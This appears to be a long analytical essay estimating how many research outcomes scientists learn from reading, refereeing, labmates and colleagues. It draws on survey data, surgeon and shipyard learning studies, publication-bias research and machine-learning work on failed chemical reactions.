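Recent surveys show that AI tools have spread quickly among researchers, but not whether scientists now open fewer papers. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) cites a survey of 2,430 researchers by the publisher Wiley, in which 84% used AI tools in their work in August 2025, up from 57% a year earlier. Elsevier, another publisher, found a rise from 37% to 58%, according to *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*. Far fewer people seem to depend on AI to find papers. In *AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions* (2025), 23% of respondents used it for this, and almost all of them also used other methods.

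*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes how one team used AI summaries to sort 280 papers. The team read at most the abstract and the AI summary of papers that looked marginal, and skimmed the introduction, methods and conclusion of those that looked relevant, partly to catch mistakes in the summary. They read a paper in full if it was a key source or the AI had made several errors about it.

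Under Tenopir and King's definition, the marginal papers would not count as readings, even though the team may have learned their results. AI summaries could therefore lower the number of articles scientists read while raising the number of results they see. They may also replace some kinds of reading more than others. The six graduate researchers interviewed for *TreeReader* (2025), a tool for reading papers through summaries, found AI summaries useful mainly outside their core field. Six people are too few to show whether most scientists are like them, but if they are, scientists will keep reading the papers closest to their own decisions.

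A summary also leaves out much of what a reader needs to judge the work. The Scholarly Kitchen's opinion piece *Zero Click Readership* (2026) warns that early-career researchers who rely on summaries may not learn to evaluate manuscripts critically.

The papers behind a summary may also not be independent. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a literature in which some authors copy an AI's answer into papers it writes for them. If enough authors do careful work, their results outweigh the AI's errors, and a summary is more reliable than any single paper. But once copied papers pass a certain share, the summary repeats the AI's answer. A reader who sees thirty papers agree may then have seen only one outcome, like the chemist whose five lessons all came from one contaminated bottle.

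### From readings to outcomes

At 264 readings a year, a scientist would reach 7,920 in thirty years. The thirty-year total is 5,400 at the 2012 median of 15 a month and 3,600 at the 2018 median of 10. Several things reduce these totals.

**Repeat readings.** Scientists read some articles more than once. In 2005, 73% of readings were first readings, so 280 readings a year covered about 204 different articles. In 2018, 67% were first readings.

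**Prior knowledge.** Readers often know what an article reports before they open it, because a colleague told them or they saw it cited in another paper. In 2005, 51% of respondents already knew the information in the last article they had read, and in 2012, 74% did. These readings overlap with repeat readings, since anyone who rereads a paper already knows what is in it. The share of readings that bring something new is therefore 26% on the 2012 figures. On the 2005 figures, it is 49% if the 51% includes all repeat readings, and about 36% if rereading and prior knowledge are independent.

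Research, writing and keeping up with the field accounted for 72% of readings in 2012 and 74% in 2018. The figures that Tenopir and King give for 2005 add up to 67%. Other readings were for purposes such as preparing a lecture or administrative work.

A paper read for research may offer the reader nothing to predict. It may be a review, the reader may want it only for a procedure, or it may come from a field so distant that the reader could not have judged whether the project would work. The surveys do not measure how often this happens, so the shares in the table are assumptions.

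| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings a month | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Readings in thirty years | 3,600 | 5,400 | 7,920 |
| Share that bring new information | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Share for research, writing or keeping up | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Share with a result the reader noticed and could have predicted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Papers left** | **65** | **410** | **1,360** |

The middle estimate is about ten times the scientist's own 40 outcomes but only 8% of the readings. It is very uncertain, mainly because nobody has measured the last share.

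A scientist could have predicted the results of those 410 papers, but probably predicted few of them. An abstract usually gives the main result, and a reading, as Tenopir and King define it, begins only after the abstract. A chemist who reaches the methods already knows that the catalyst worked, and can easily feel that this was to be expected. Nanda's advice to write down a prediction before the result arrives would work here too, since a scientist could guess the result from the title before reading on. Doing this for one in ten of the papers would add up to about 40 predictions in a career, the same as the number of projects the scientist chose.

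Even those predictions would be a poor test, because published papers tend to report positive results, so someone who always guessed that the method worked would usually be right.

In 2012, 62% of readers said that the last article they had read added to their general knowledge and 55% said that it inspired new thinking, but only 6% said that it made them question their own work. Reading seems to give scientists facts and ideas more often than it shows them that their judgment was wrong.

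### How many papers scientists referee

Referees are experts who assess a paper for a journal or conference before it decides whether to publish. In *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature*, Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues (2016) used the 1.1 million articles that the database MEDLINE indexed in 2015 to estimate that biomedical journals needed about 9.0 million reviews from 1.8 million referees, an average of five each.

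Many researchers do not referee at all. If everyone an editor might reasonably ask shared the work equally, each would write between 1.4 and 4.2 reviews a year. The higher figure counts only first and last authors. In biomedicine, these are usually the person who did most of the work and the person who led it, and they are the authors most likely to have chosen the project.

The busiest 20% of researchers write between 69% and 94% of the reviews. Among first and last authors, that is about 14 reviews a year for each person in the busiest fifth and between one and two for everyone else. Petchey, Fox and Haddon (2014), in *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities*, found a similar imbalance at four ecology journals. Depending on the assumptions, 12% to 44% of researchers did more than twice the refereeing that their own submissions required, and 20% to 52% did less than half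 of what theirs required.

The total of 9.0 million may be too high. In a worked example, Kovanis and colleagues take 1,000 manuscripts, of which 50 are submitted once, 100 twice and 850 three times, and arrive at 5,450 submissions. Adding them up gives 2,800. If their full calculation contains the same error, it overstates the number of reviews. They also assume 90% of refereed submissions go through a second round, so two reviews often concern the same paper.

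If each paper takes two reviews, most first and last authors would referee about 25 different papers in thirty years, and the busiest fifth would referee a little over 200. This assumes that people referee at the same rate throughout their careers. New researchers probably referee less, since editors tend to invite people who have already published.

Where scientists work also affects how much they referee. In *Global State of Peer Review* (2018), Publons, a company that records referees' work, compared regions with long-established research systems to emerging ones such as China, India and Brazil. The emerging regions produced 29% of articles between 2013 and 2017 but wrote only 19% of reviews. Editors chose referees disproportionately from their own regions. Publons co-founder Andrew Preston argued that scientists who receive fewer invitations lose chances to see new research, learn what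 journals want and develop critical skills.

ICLR 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, an average of 4.2 each. Someone who reviewed at that rate for two conferences a year would see about 250 submissions in thirty years, more than a typical biomedical scientist in the busiest fifth. Demand for reviews is also growing. Submissions to NeurIPS, another large conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

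### What a referee sees that a reader does not

A referee typically spends four to five hours on a paper, compared with about half an hour for a reader. More importantly, the referee has to commit to a judgment and write down the reasons for it, while a reader can forget a vague feeling that a paper is weak. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected the reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The median review made seven separate points, such as a missing control or a claim that went beyond the data.

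Referees also see work that readers never will, including dull questions and badly designed experiments, because journals reject many manuscripts and some of those never appear anywhere. Referees do not see every submission, because editors reject some without sending them out for review. Kovanis and colleagues assumed that editors reject a quarter of submissions this way.

Some journals and conferences then show referees the other reviews and the decision. The papers in *Nature* and its sister journals had an average of 2.9 reviews each, so a referee there could compare their points with those of about two colleagues. This feedback can arrive within weeks or months, which is fast for research. Referees learn from it which flaws they missed and what editors care about. They learn less about who was right, because referees often disagree.

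A referee who leaves the judgment to an AI gets less of this practice. In NeurIPS's *2026 AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment* (2026), the organisers randomly decide, for each paper, whether a participating reviewer works unaided or can consult a language model, with or without structured guidance. A reviewer may learn more than usual by reading the paper first and then asking the model for objections, but one who starts with the model's objections has none of their own to compare them with.

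Even an unaided referee usually sees the result before judging the paper, so refereeing is better practice at telling whether a result is sound and important than at predicting which projects will work. Grant reviewers must judge a project before it starts, but a rejected project may never happen, and one that goes ahead takes years to produce a result.

A referee learns from the decision on a paper what the editor thought of it, but not whether the idea was right. Suppose a chemist recommends rejecting a manuscript because the reported yield looks implausibly high. The chemist may learn within months that the editor agreed. Other laboratories may later find out whether the yield was real, but they have no reason to tell the chemist, who would have to remember the paper and look for the answer.

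## Results learned from students, colleagues and lab talk

Scientists learn many results from the people around them, including students they supervise, members of their own laboratory, and friends elsewhere who mention what went wrong. For example, a chemist who doubts a yield reported by the laboratory next door would soon hear if nobody there could repeat it. Scientists learn fewer results this way than from papers, but these results include failures that nobody writes up. Scientists also often know about the project before the result comes in, so they have a chance to predict it.

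### Students and postdocs

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, estimated that one engineering professor in the United States produces 7.8 new PhDs over a career. They adapted the measure from epidemiology, where it is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021 and got 8.1. They divided the PhDs awarded each year by the number of professors and multiplied by 20, the average length of a faculty career in years.

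The average varies widely by discipline, from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 15.4 in materials. Environmental engineering is higher still, at 17.3, but some universities report its students and professors under civil engineering, and the average for the two fields together is 6.3.

An average engineering professor graduates eight doctoral students in 20 years, or 0.4 a year. If a doctorate takes five years, the professor has about two doctoral students at any time.

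Professors also supervise postdocs, who have a doctorate and a temporary research job. Postdoc numbers vary even more. Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues (2014) describe an "explosive increase" in biomedical postdocs. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied four biology laboratories with a total of 33 postdocs and 18 graduate students. One laboratory had 22 of the postdocs, and the other three had 11 postdocs and 13 students between them.

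Suppose a professor supervises eight doctoral students and four postdocs, who each finish three projects. The professor follows all 36 projects to the end. Some of these already count among the professor's own outcomes, because the professor helped choose them. If half do, the other 18 are second-hand.

Roy and colleagues estimate that only about one in eight engineering PhDs gets a permanent or tenure-track faculty job, so most scientists never supervise a doctoral student. They learn instead from the people they work with, as professors did before they had students.

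### Inside the laboratory meeting

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He interviewed the scientists, read their grant proposals and drafts, and recorded the weekly meetings where one member presents recent work and everyone else questions it. He made the meetings his main source because in interviews the scientists often could not remember the steps in developing an idea.

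Dunbar reports the outcomes of ten projects in three of these laboratories. Six led to discoveries or breakthroughs, one produced two publications without reaching its goal, two made little progress and one failed. Someone who only read the journals would probably have heard of the first seven, but a member of the right laboratory would also have known about the other three.

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, counted 28 projects, 165 experiments and 417 results discussed at 12 meetings in three molecular biology laboratories. Of the results, 223 (53%) were inconsistent with what the scientists had predicted. The scientists blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of these and considered a theoretical explanation for only 27. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 happened again. For those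 84, they offered 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones.

A new student who attends enough of these meetings learns how often a surprising result recurs when the experiment is repeated, and when experienced people stop blaming the equipment. In these laboratories, surprising results recurred a little over half the time. But there were about 15 results for every project, so the student learns mostly about experiments rather than about which projects to start.

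Surprises also got most of the group's attention. In four meetings of the largest laboratory, Dunbar counted 22 expected findings, 18 unexpected ones and 30 from exploratory work where nobody had made a prediction. The expected findings prompted 23 exchanges between the presenter and the others, and the unexpected ones prompted 176, or about ten each. He saw little attempt to explain surprises away, which seems to conflict with Fugelsang and colleagues' finding that scientists blamed 196 surprises on method. But the two analyses cover different meetings and classify explanations differently. The scientists in Fugelsang's study also retested most of their surprises, so blaming the method didn't mean ignoring the result.

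The group often changed the presenter's mind. One postdoc who worked on HIV presented five sets of findings and drew 11 general conclusions from them. Colleagues narrowed, widened, replaced or threw out seven. A postdoc who worked alone would have kept all 11, at least for a while.

Scientists also keep using other people's results. Dunbar's scientists often reasoned by analogy, and 40 of the 99 analogies he recorded compared two things in the same organism. In 31 of those 40, the speaker was recalling a particular case, and 22 of the 31 cases were experiments the laboratory had done. Between them, the members of a lab remember what the group has tried. Nanda's advice to learn from mentors makes sense partly because a mentor remembers many such cases.

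### Failures that people talk about

Outside the laboratory, scientists hear about failures at conferences, on visits and in messages from old friends. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used the term "invisible college" for an informal circle of researchers who keep up with each other's work. Such talk leaves little record, so any estimate of how many results scientists learn this way is a guess.

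Scientists probably hear about some kinds of failure more often than others. Woo and Walsh (2025), in *The Cycle of Doubt*, describe the work of producing data, such as preparing samples and operating instruments, as riddled with potential failures. Many of these have a cause that fits into one sentence, such as "That supplier's enzyme is dead", which is useful to hear and not very embarrassing to say. It is harder to explain briefly why everyone slowly lost interest in a project, and the person who chose it may not want to discuss it. Scientists are therefore probably more likely to be warned off a reagent than a research question through gossip, though the second warning would save them more time.

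Someone who describes their own failed experiment also explains it, and the explanation may be too kind to them. KC, Staats and Gino, in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, review psychological research in which people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on those people. Suppose a friend tells the chemist that a catalyst failed because the furnace was unreliable. The chemist may privately decide that the friend is careless, and neither of them considers that the catalyst might have been a bad idea.

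### A rough count

The table adds up the projects that a scientist hears about from other people and did not help to choose. It splits a thirty-year career into about eight years as a student and postdoc in someone else's laboratory and about 20 as a professor. Only the number of doctoral students is based on measurement. The middle case assumes six labmates, guided by the three biology laboratories of ordinary size, which had six to ten students and postdocs. But these were leading laboratories, and many groups are smaller.

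| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and postdocs supervised | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| Projects each | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Share the professor did not help choose | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Supervised projects** | **3** | **18** | **70** |
| Years in someone else's laboratory | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Other researchers there | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Projects each of them finishes in a year | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| **Labmates' projects** | **9** | **34** | **100** |
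| Colleagues elsewhere whose work the scientist follows | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Projects heard about to the end, per colleague | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Colleagues' projects** | **30** | **120** | **450** |
| **Total** | **42** | **172** | **620** |

In the middle case, the scientist learns the outcomes of about 170 projects, roughly four times the 40 they helped choose. They watch only 52 of the projects closely and hear about the other 120 in outline. Some of these projects also appear in the count of papers read, because colleagues publish their successes. A researcher who spends a whole career on other people's teams would supervise fewer projects and learn from many more labmates' projects, about 120 over 28 years at the middle rates.

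### What surgeons learn from each other

Researchers have measured how much people learn from watching others' projects, compared with choosing their own, more carefully in surgery than in science. KC and colleagues followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts from 1999 to 2009 as they learned a new way to perform bypass operations without stopping the heart. The data covered 6,516 operations. An operation counted as a success if the patient left hospital alive, and about 3% of patients died.

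For each operation, the researchers counted the surgeon's previous successes and failures at the new procedure, and those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They then estimated how each count related to the patient's odds of dying, adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, and fixed differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

| One more of these | Change in the next patient's odds of dying |
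|---|---|
| The surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower |
| The surgeon's own failure | 19% higher |
| A colleague's failure | 3.5% lower |
| A colleague's success | No detectable change |

Surgeons seemed to learn from their own successes and their colleagues' failures, but to get worse after their own failures. KC and colleagues think this is because surgeons tend to blame their own failures on circumstances, and a surgeon who puts a death down to bad luck has no reason to change anything. Their data could not test that explanation. Surgeons who take on sicker patients will also have more deaths. The researchers found no link between a surgeon's past failures and the measured risk of later patients, but they could not rule out unmeasured risks that changed over time.

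In a version of the analysis that let the effect vary, each earlier success reduced the harm from another failure of the surgeon's own, and the harm reached zero at about 275 successes. The average surgeon in the data had done only 92 of the operations. A later study, *Giving up learning from failures?*, reports instead that heart surgeons learned from their own failures up to a point and then stopped.

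Results at other hospitals made no detectable difference to a surgeon's performance. Scientists are usually more like a surgeon hearing about another hospital than one hearing from a colleague at the same hospital. KC and colleagues could not observe what surgeons told each other, so they cannot say whether surgeons never heard about results elsewhere or heard about them and did not benefit.

### A flaw in the usual method

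Several studies of learning from failure put counts of past successes and past failures into the same equation. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that this can produce evidence of learning where there is none. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of earlier outcomes, and the standard analysis typically produced a statistically significant result.

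Between one failure and the next, the count of past successes rises while the count of past failures stays the same. Each stretch ends in a failure, so the failure always comes when the success count is at its highest for that stretch. The analysis therefore estimates that successes make people worse. To fit a failure rate that is really constant, it must then estimate that each past failure brings the risk back down.

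The flaw makes failures look instructive and successes look harmful. KC et al. found the reverse for surgeons' own records, so the flaw is unlikely to have produced that result. It is more of a concern for the benefit from colleagues' failures, which was significant only at the 10% level. The argument about stretches does not apply directly there, because the colleagues' count excludes the surgeon's own operations, but running totals of chance events can also make the usual significance tests unreliable.

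Bennett and Snyder then used a method that avoids the problem to test, in more than 111,000 American liver transplants, whether a death within a day of surgery changed the results of the next few operations at the same centre. If anything, the next patient after a death was more likely to die, by about 0.7 percentage points on a base of about 1%. Deaths further back had no clear relationship with later results. The data identified centres but not surgeons, so the next operation could have been a colleague's, and colleagues showed no sign of learning either. The method looks back only ten operations, so it would miss slower learning. The journal Strategy Science (2026) gave the paper its best-paper award, and the awards committee noted that the same equation is common in research on mergers and alliances.

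### Rockets and ships

The flaw could explain much of the best-known evidence for learning from failure. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch rockets and found that they learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. The organisations also lost what they had learned from success more quickly than what they had learned from failure, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). But the standard equation tends to produce Madsen and Desai's main finding even from random data.

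If the rocket result is real, it need not contradict the one about surgeons. KC and colleagues suggest that an organisation may replace the manager whose launch failed, while the other managers stay and remember what went wrong. Similarly, a student whose project failed may leave research, while the labmates who saw it fail stay and learn from it.

Shipyards give a more direct comparison between a learner's own experience and other people's. In *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, Thornton and Thompson (2001) studied American shipbuilding in the Second World War, when many yards were building ships at the same time. They estimated how much a ship built elsewhere raised a yard's productivity, as a fraction of the gain from a ship the yard built itself. The fraction was small, but so many ships were built elsewhere that learning from other yards may have raised productivity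 more than a yard's own experience did.

Both findings can be true because the other yards built so many more ships. A yard's effective experience is *E* + *wF*, where *E* is the number of ships it has built, *F* is the number built elsewhere and *w* is how much a ship built elsewhere counts as a fraction of one the yard built itself. If *w* is 0.05, a yard that has built 20 ships while others built 600 gets the equivalent of 30 ships from the others, more than from its own 20.

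Even the value of the yards' own experience is uncertain. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson found that much of the rise in output per worker at one of the largest yards coincided with more machinery and lower quality, measured by the chance that a ship developed serious fractures. Crediting the whole rise to experience would overstate what the workers had learned.

### From operations to research projects

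Surgery differs from research in ways that affect what an outsider can learn. A surgeon repeats a standard operation and knows within days whether the patient survived, whereas a chemist's next project will not closely resemble the last one, and two people can disagree for years about whether it succeeded. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, point out that the evidence for learning from failure comes from settings where causes are fairly clear and failures are rare. Innovative experiments fail often and for obscure reasons, and they argue that these failures may sometimes make later success less likely.

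People also work hard to find out why a rocket or shuttle was lost. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that the commission on the shuttle *Columbia* reviewed 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months. A supervisor and student may spend only an hour discussing a failed doctoral project.

The rarity of failure also changes how much each outcome can teach. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits. When 3% of patients die, a death carries about 5 bits and a survival about 0.04. When half of all projects fail, a failure and a success carry 1 bit each. Surgeons may learn more from colleagues' failures partly because those failures are unusual, and that reason mostly doesn't apply to research. KC and colleagues ask how their results would change in a field where success is rare, such as the search for a cure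 for cancer.

Their figures still allow a rough estimate of *w* for people who work together. In their model, a hundred operations by colleagues, of which 97 succeed and three fail, lower the log odds of dying by 0.125 (0.00019 for each success and 0.0354 for each failure). In a separate analysis that ignored outcomes, a hundred of the surgeon's own operations lowered them by 0.217, so a colleague's operation was worth about 0.6 of one's own. This estimate is very uncertain. The standard error on the 97 successes alone is 0.157, more than the whole 0.125, so the data are also consistent with a weight of zero or of more than one.

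The weights in the next table are at most that 0.6, because research outcomes are less clear than surgical ones and projects are less alike. Even a labmate's project gets 0.6 only in the high case. A colleague's project that the scientist hears about only in outline gets less, because the scientist knows little about what else the colleague could have done, and because surgeons seemed to gain nothing from other hospitals. Papers get the least, because the reader usually sees the result before trying to predict it.

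| What one outcome is worth, in own outcomes | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project followed closely in the same laboratory | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A project heard about from a colleague elsewhere | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A paper whose result the reader could have predicted | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

These figures are judgments based roughly on evidence from surgeons and shipyards, not measurements. They apply to learning which projects to choose. Other people's work may be worth much more for learning a technique, since some know-how can be learned only through contact with people who have it.

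The weights could also be too low, because each one compares what a scientist learns from someone else's outcome with what they learn from their own. If scientists explain away their own failures as readily as surgeons seem to, they learn less from their own outcomes than it appears, and a colleague's outcome should count for more by comparison. For example, a chemist who blamed the furnace when the catalyst failed may have learned less from that year than the student at the next bench, who had no reason to defend the idea.

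## Failures and know-how missing from the written record

Most scientists learn about more research outcomes from papers than from any other source. But many failed projects never become papers, and papers about successful projects often omit know-how that another laboratory would need to repeat the work. Both kinds of missing information would help scientists choose projects.

### How many failures go unpublished

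Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null or negative ones. One way to gauge it is to compare ordinary papers with registered reports. For a registered report, referees assess the question and method before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees in principle to publish whatever they find. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but 44% of the registered reports.

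Unpublished failures may explain only part of this gap. Scheel and colleagues also suspect that ordinary papers contain more false positives, apparent effects produced by chance. Researchers may also prefer the registered format for hypotheses they doubt. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons with smaller gaps, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. In both, the first group included studies with a registered plan but no journal's promise to publish.

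A reader who knows that 96% of papers report success learns little from one more success. Finding out whether the hypothesis held up gives the reader 0.24 bits of information on average for an ordinary paper in this sample and 0.99 bits for a registered report. About four ordinary papers therefore provide as much of this information as one registered report.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, measured the missing studies directly. They used an American programme that runs survey experiments chosen by competitive review, which gave them a full list of the experiments researchers had tried. They followed 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, searching for papers and emailing the researchers when they found none. About 60% of the experiments with strong support for their hypotheses appeared in print, compared with 50% of those with mixed results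 and 20% of those with null results.

Researchers did most of this filtering themselves. They never wrote up 65% of the null results. Once they wrote up an experiment, the strength of its results made no significant difference to whether a journal published it. Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed explanations from researchers who had dropped a null result. Fifteen thought the result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting, and nine had given priority to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Someone who read either paper would not know that a better study had failed to find the effect.

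The same data give a rough check on how many unpublished projects a scientist has for each published one. Journals published 48% of the experiments, leaving 1.1 unpublished experiments for each published one, close to the ratio assumed in the middle estimate of a typical career. The true ratio could be higher, because these researchers had worked hard to win their data and so had more reason than most to publish. It could also be lower, because one project may include several experiments.

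In 2024 the publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers about null results. According to its white paper *The state of null results*, 7,057 of them had obtained some. Of these, 32% had told individual researchers in their field about them, 32% had presented them at a conference and 30% had submitted them to a journal. Another 6% had posted a preprint and 6% had deposited the data, while a quarter had never tried to share them. People who care about null results were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may overstate how much researchers share.

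Among those who had submitted a paper based on null results, 58% said a journal had accepted their most recent one. They make up about 17% of everyone with null results to report. Of the researchers who valued sharing but had never tried it, 69% thought journals were unlikely to accept such papers. Evidence from Franco and colleagues suggests that these fears are exaggerated, though researchers may write up only the null results they expect to publish.

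### What a reader of papers sees

Suppose a method works in 20% of the projects that try it, and researchers publish 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures. For every 100 projects, journals then contain 16 of the 20 successes and 8 of the 80 failures, so a reader sees the method work in two-thirds of the papers.

If researchers publish a share *s* of successes and a share *f* of failures, the odds that a published result is a success are the true odds of success multiplied by *s*/*f*. Here the true odds are one to four and *s*/*f* is 8, so the published odds are two to one. The table applies the same method to two measured cases. For antidepressant trials, *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* gives publication rates of 98% for positive results and 48% for negative ones.

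| | Successes published | Failures published | *s*/*f* | How often a method with a 20% success rate works in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| Survey experiments (Franco and colleagues) | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Antidepressant trials | 98% | 48% | 2 | 34% |

Someone choosing between methods mostly needs to know which works more often. If *s*/*f* is the same for every method, publication bias doesn't change their ranking. With the ratio of 8, a method that works half the time would succeed in 89% of papers and still look better than the one that succeeds in 67% of them.

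The ranking of methods can change when the ratio between the publication rates of successes and failures differs from one method to another. Researchers may be more willing to publish a famous method's failures because more people are interested in them. Suppose the famous method works 40% of the time, and researchers publish 80% of its successes and 40% of its failures. Successes then make up 57% of its published results, and it looks worse than the obscure method that actually works half as often.

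Citation counts can also make a published failure look unimportant. One materials scientist in Springer Nature's survey had shown that a line of research on removing sulphur from coal was based only on false positives. Many people read the paper and research in the area essentially stopped, so almost nobody was left to cite it. A model that learns to judge research from citations, like the one Tong and colleagues trained, would learn to rate such a paper poorly.

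### The laser that nobody could build from papers

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down or cannot write down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was recognising a familiar face, which most people do easily without being able to say how.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had developed the design, and published descriptions were available. Collins found that no laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Those that did succeed had been in touch with people who had a working laser. Talking to a go-between who had never built one did not help, and even contact with someone who had built one did not guarantee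 success.

Some of the missing know-how was simple enough to state in a sentence. The wires from the laser's capacitors, which store electric charge, had to be short. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are. Someone who happened to place the parts close together could have a working laser without realising the distance mattered. Rival laboratories may also keep such details to themselves.

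Other know-how is harder to put into words. A learner might need to stand beside an experienced builder to find out what a healthy electrical discharge looks like. A video could record some of this even if nobody can describe it. The hardest know-how to record is whatever builders do without noticing, because they do not know there is anything to record.

In *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019) tried to recover some of chemists' tacit knowledge. They define chemical intuition as the unwritten guidelines that chemists use to find the right conditions for a synthesis. Because failed attempts usually go unreported, they reconstructed a typical series of them for HKUST-1, a porous crystal, from a search that ended with the highest surface area yet reported for the material. They then used machine learning to extract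 the intuition from those attempts. If this works, part of what looks like a chemist's personal gift is knowledge of patterns they saw in unpublished results.

Tacit knowledge matters for choosing projects because a scientist who lacks it can misread a failure. A laboratory that could not build the laser from the papers might have concluded that the design was bad, when the only fault was the length of a wire.

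### Do the missing failures teach anything?

A model trained on many published successes may still fail to predict which recipes work. In *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*, Beker and colleagues (2022) trained models on more than 10,000 carefully selected published examples of the Suzuki–Miyaura reaction, a common way to join two carbon-based molecules. The models could not usefully predict the best conditions, even when they only had to choose a solvent and a base. Beker and colleagues think the likely reasons are that chemists favour certain recipes, that some ingredients are easier to get, and that the data contained too few failures.

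A laboratory's notebooks contain many more failures than its papers. Alexander Norquist, a chemist at Haverford College, says in the college's account of his group's work that a paper describing five compounds might rest on a hundred reactions. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a model on failed and successful reactions from his laboratory's notebooks to predict which recipes would form crystals. When they tried it on new organic ingredients, its recipes worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those of experienced chemists, according to the magazine ChemistryViews.

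That result does not show how much the failures contributed, because it compares the model with chemists rather than with a model trained only on successes. A group led by the chemist Frank Glorius came closer to isolating their effect. The group took data on four common organic reactions and added error to the measurements, reduced the amount of data, or removed the negative results. ChemistryViews reports that the added error did the least harm and that removing the negative results made a fundamental difference.

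Recording failed reactions still leaves out the ones nobody tried. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to the Haverford study, found that 17% of the organic ingredients in one family of crystals appeared in 79% of the published structures. To test whether the popular ingredients worked better, the researchers ran ten randomly chosen reactions with each of 55 ingredients. At least one reaction succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular ingredients and for 21 of the 28 unpopular or unused ones. Chemists had kept using familiar ingredients that showed no sign of working better.

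Jia and colleagues then trained one model on 467 reactions that chemists had chosen and another on 370 random reactions, with failures included in both sets. They tested both models on 110 new reactions, of which 41 worked, so always predicting failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on chemists' choices was right 69% of the time and the model trained on random reactions 79%, despite having a fifth fewer examples. The models' predictions differed on 23 reactions. The model trained on chemists' choices predicted failure for all 23, but 16 of them worked.

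The test reactions were random too, which favoured the model trained on random reactions. Later, the researchers tried recipes that only one of the models had recommended. For the two ingredients where both models had such recommendations, the model trained on chemists' choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 against 12. For six other ingredients, only the model trained on random reactions had any, and at least one worked for each. Records of chemists' choices seem to be a good guide near the recipes chemists already use, but a poor one further away.

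The best indication of how much a failure is worth comes from *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, in which Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the product of a reaction. With only 22 successful reactions to learn from, ordinary training did not improve on the starting model, which was right about 55% of the time, but a method that also used 748 failures reached 59%. With 220 successes, the method that used failures reached 63%, compared with 68% for ordinary training.

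In that test, 198 extra successes raised accuracy by almost four times as many points as the 748 failures did. One reason may be that a reaction has one main product and many wrong ones, so a success shows the main product while a failure rules out only one wrong one. The researchers also made the failures artificially, by moving an atom to the wrong place in the product. On real laboratory data, where a failure meant a yield below about 1%, using failures raised accuracy from 61% to 64% when successes were scarce, and from 88% to 89% when they were plentiful.

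Predicting whether a project will work is simpler than predicting a reaction's product, because there are only two possible outcomes. Failures should therefore be more informative when deciding whether to start a project, especially if the scientist has seen few successes.

### Recording decisions as they happen

Failures would be easier to learn from if laboratories recorded them automatically. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) propose that scientific instruments keep an Instrument Trace, a continuous record of everything the instrument did. To see how much existing files already contain, they analysed about 118,000 events in the 2023 to 2026 files of an atomic force microscope, which scans surfaces with a fine tip.

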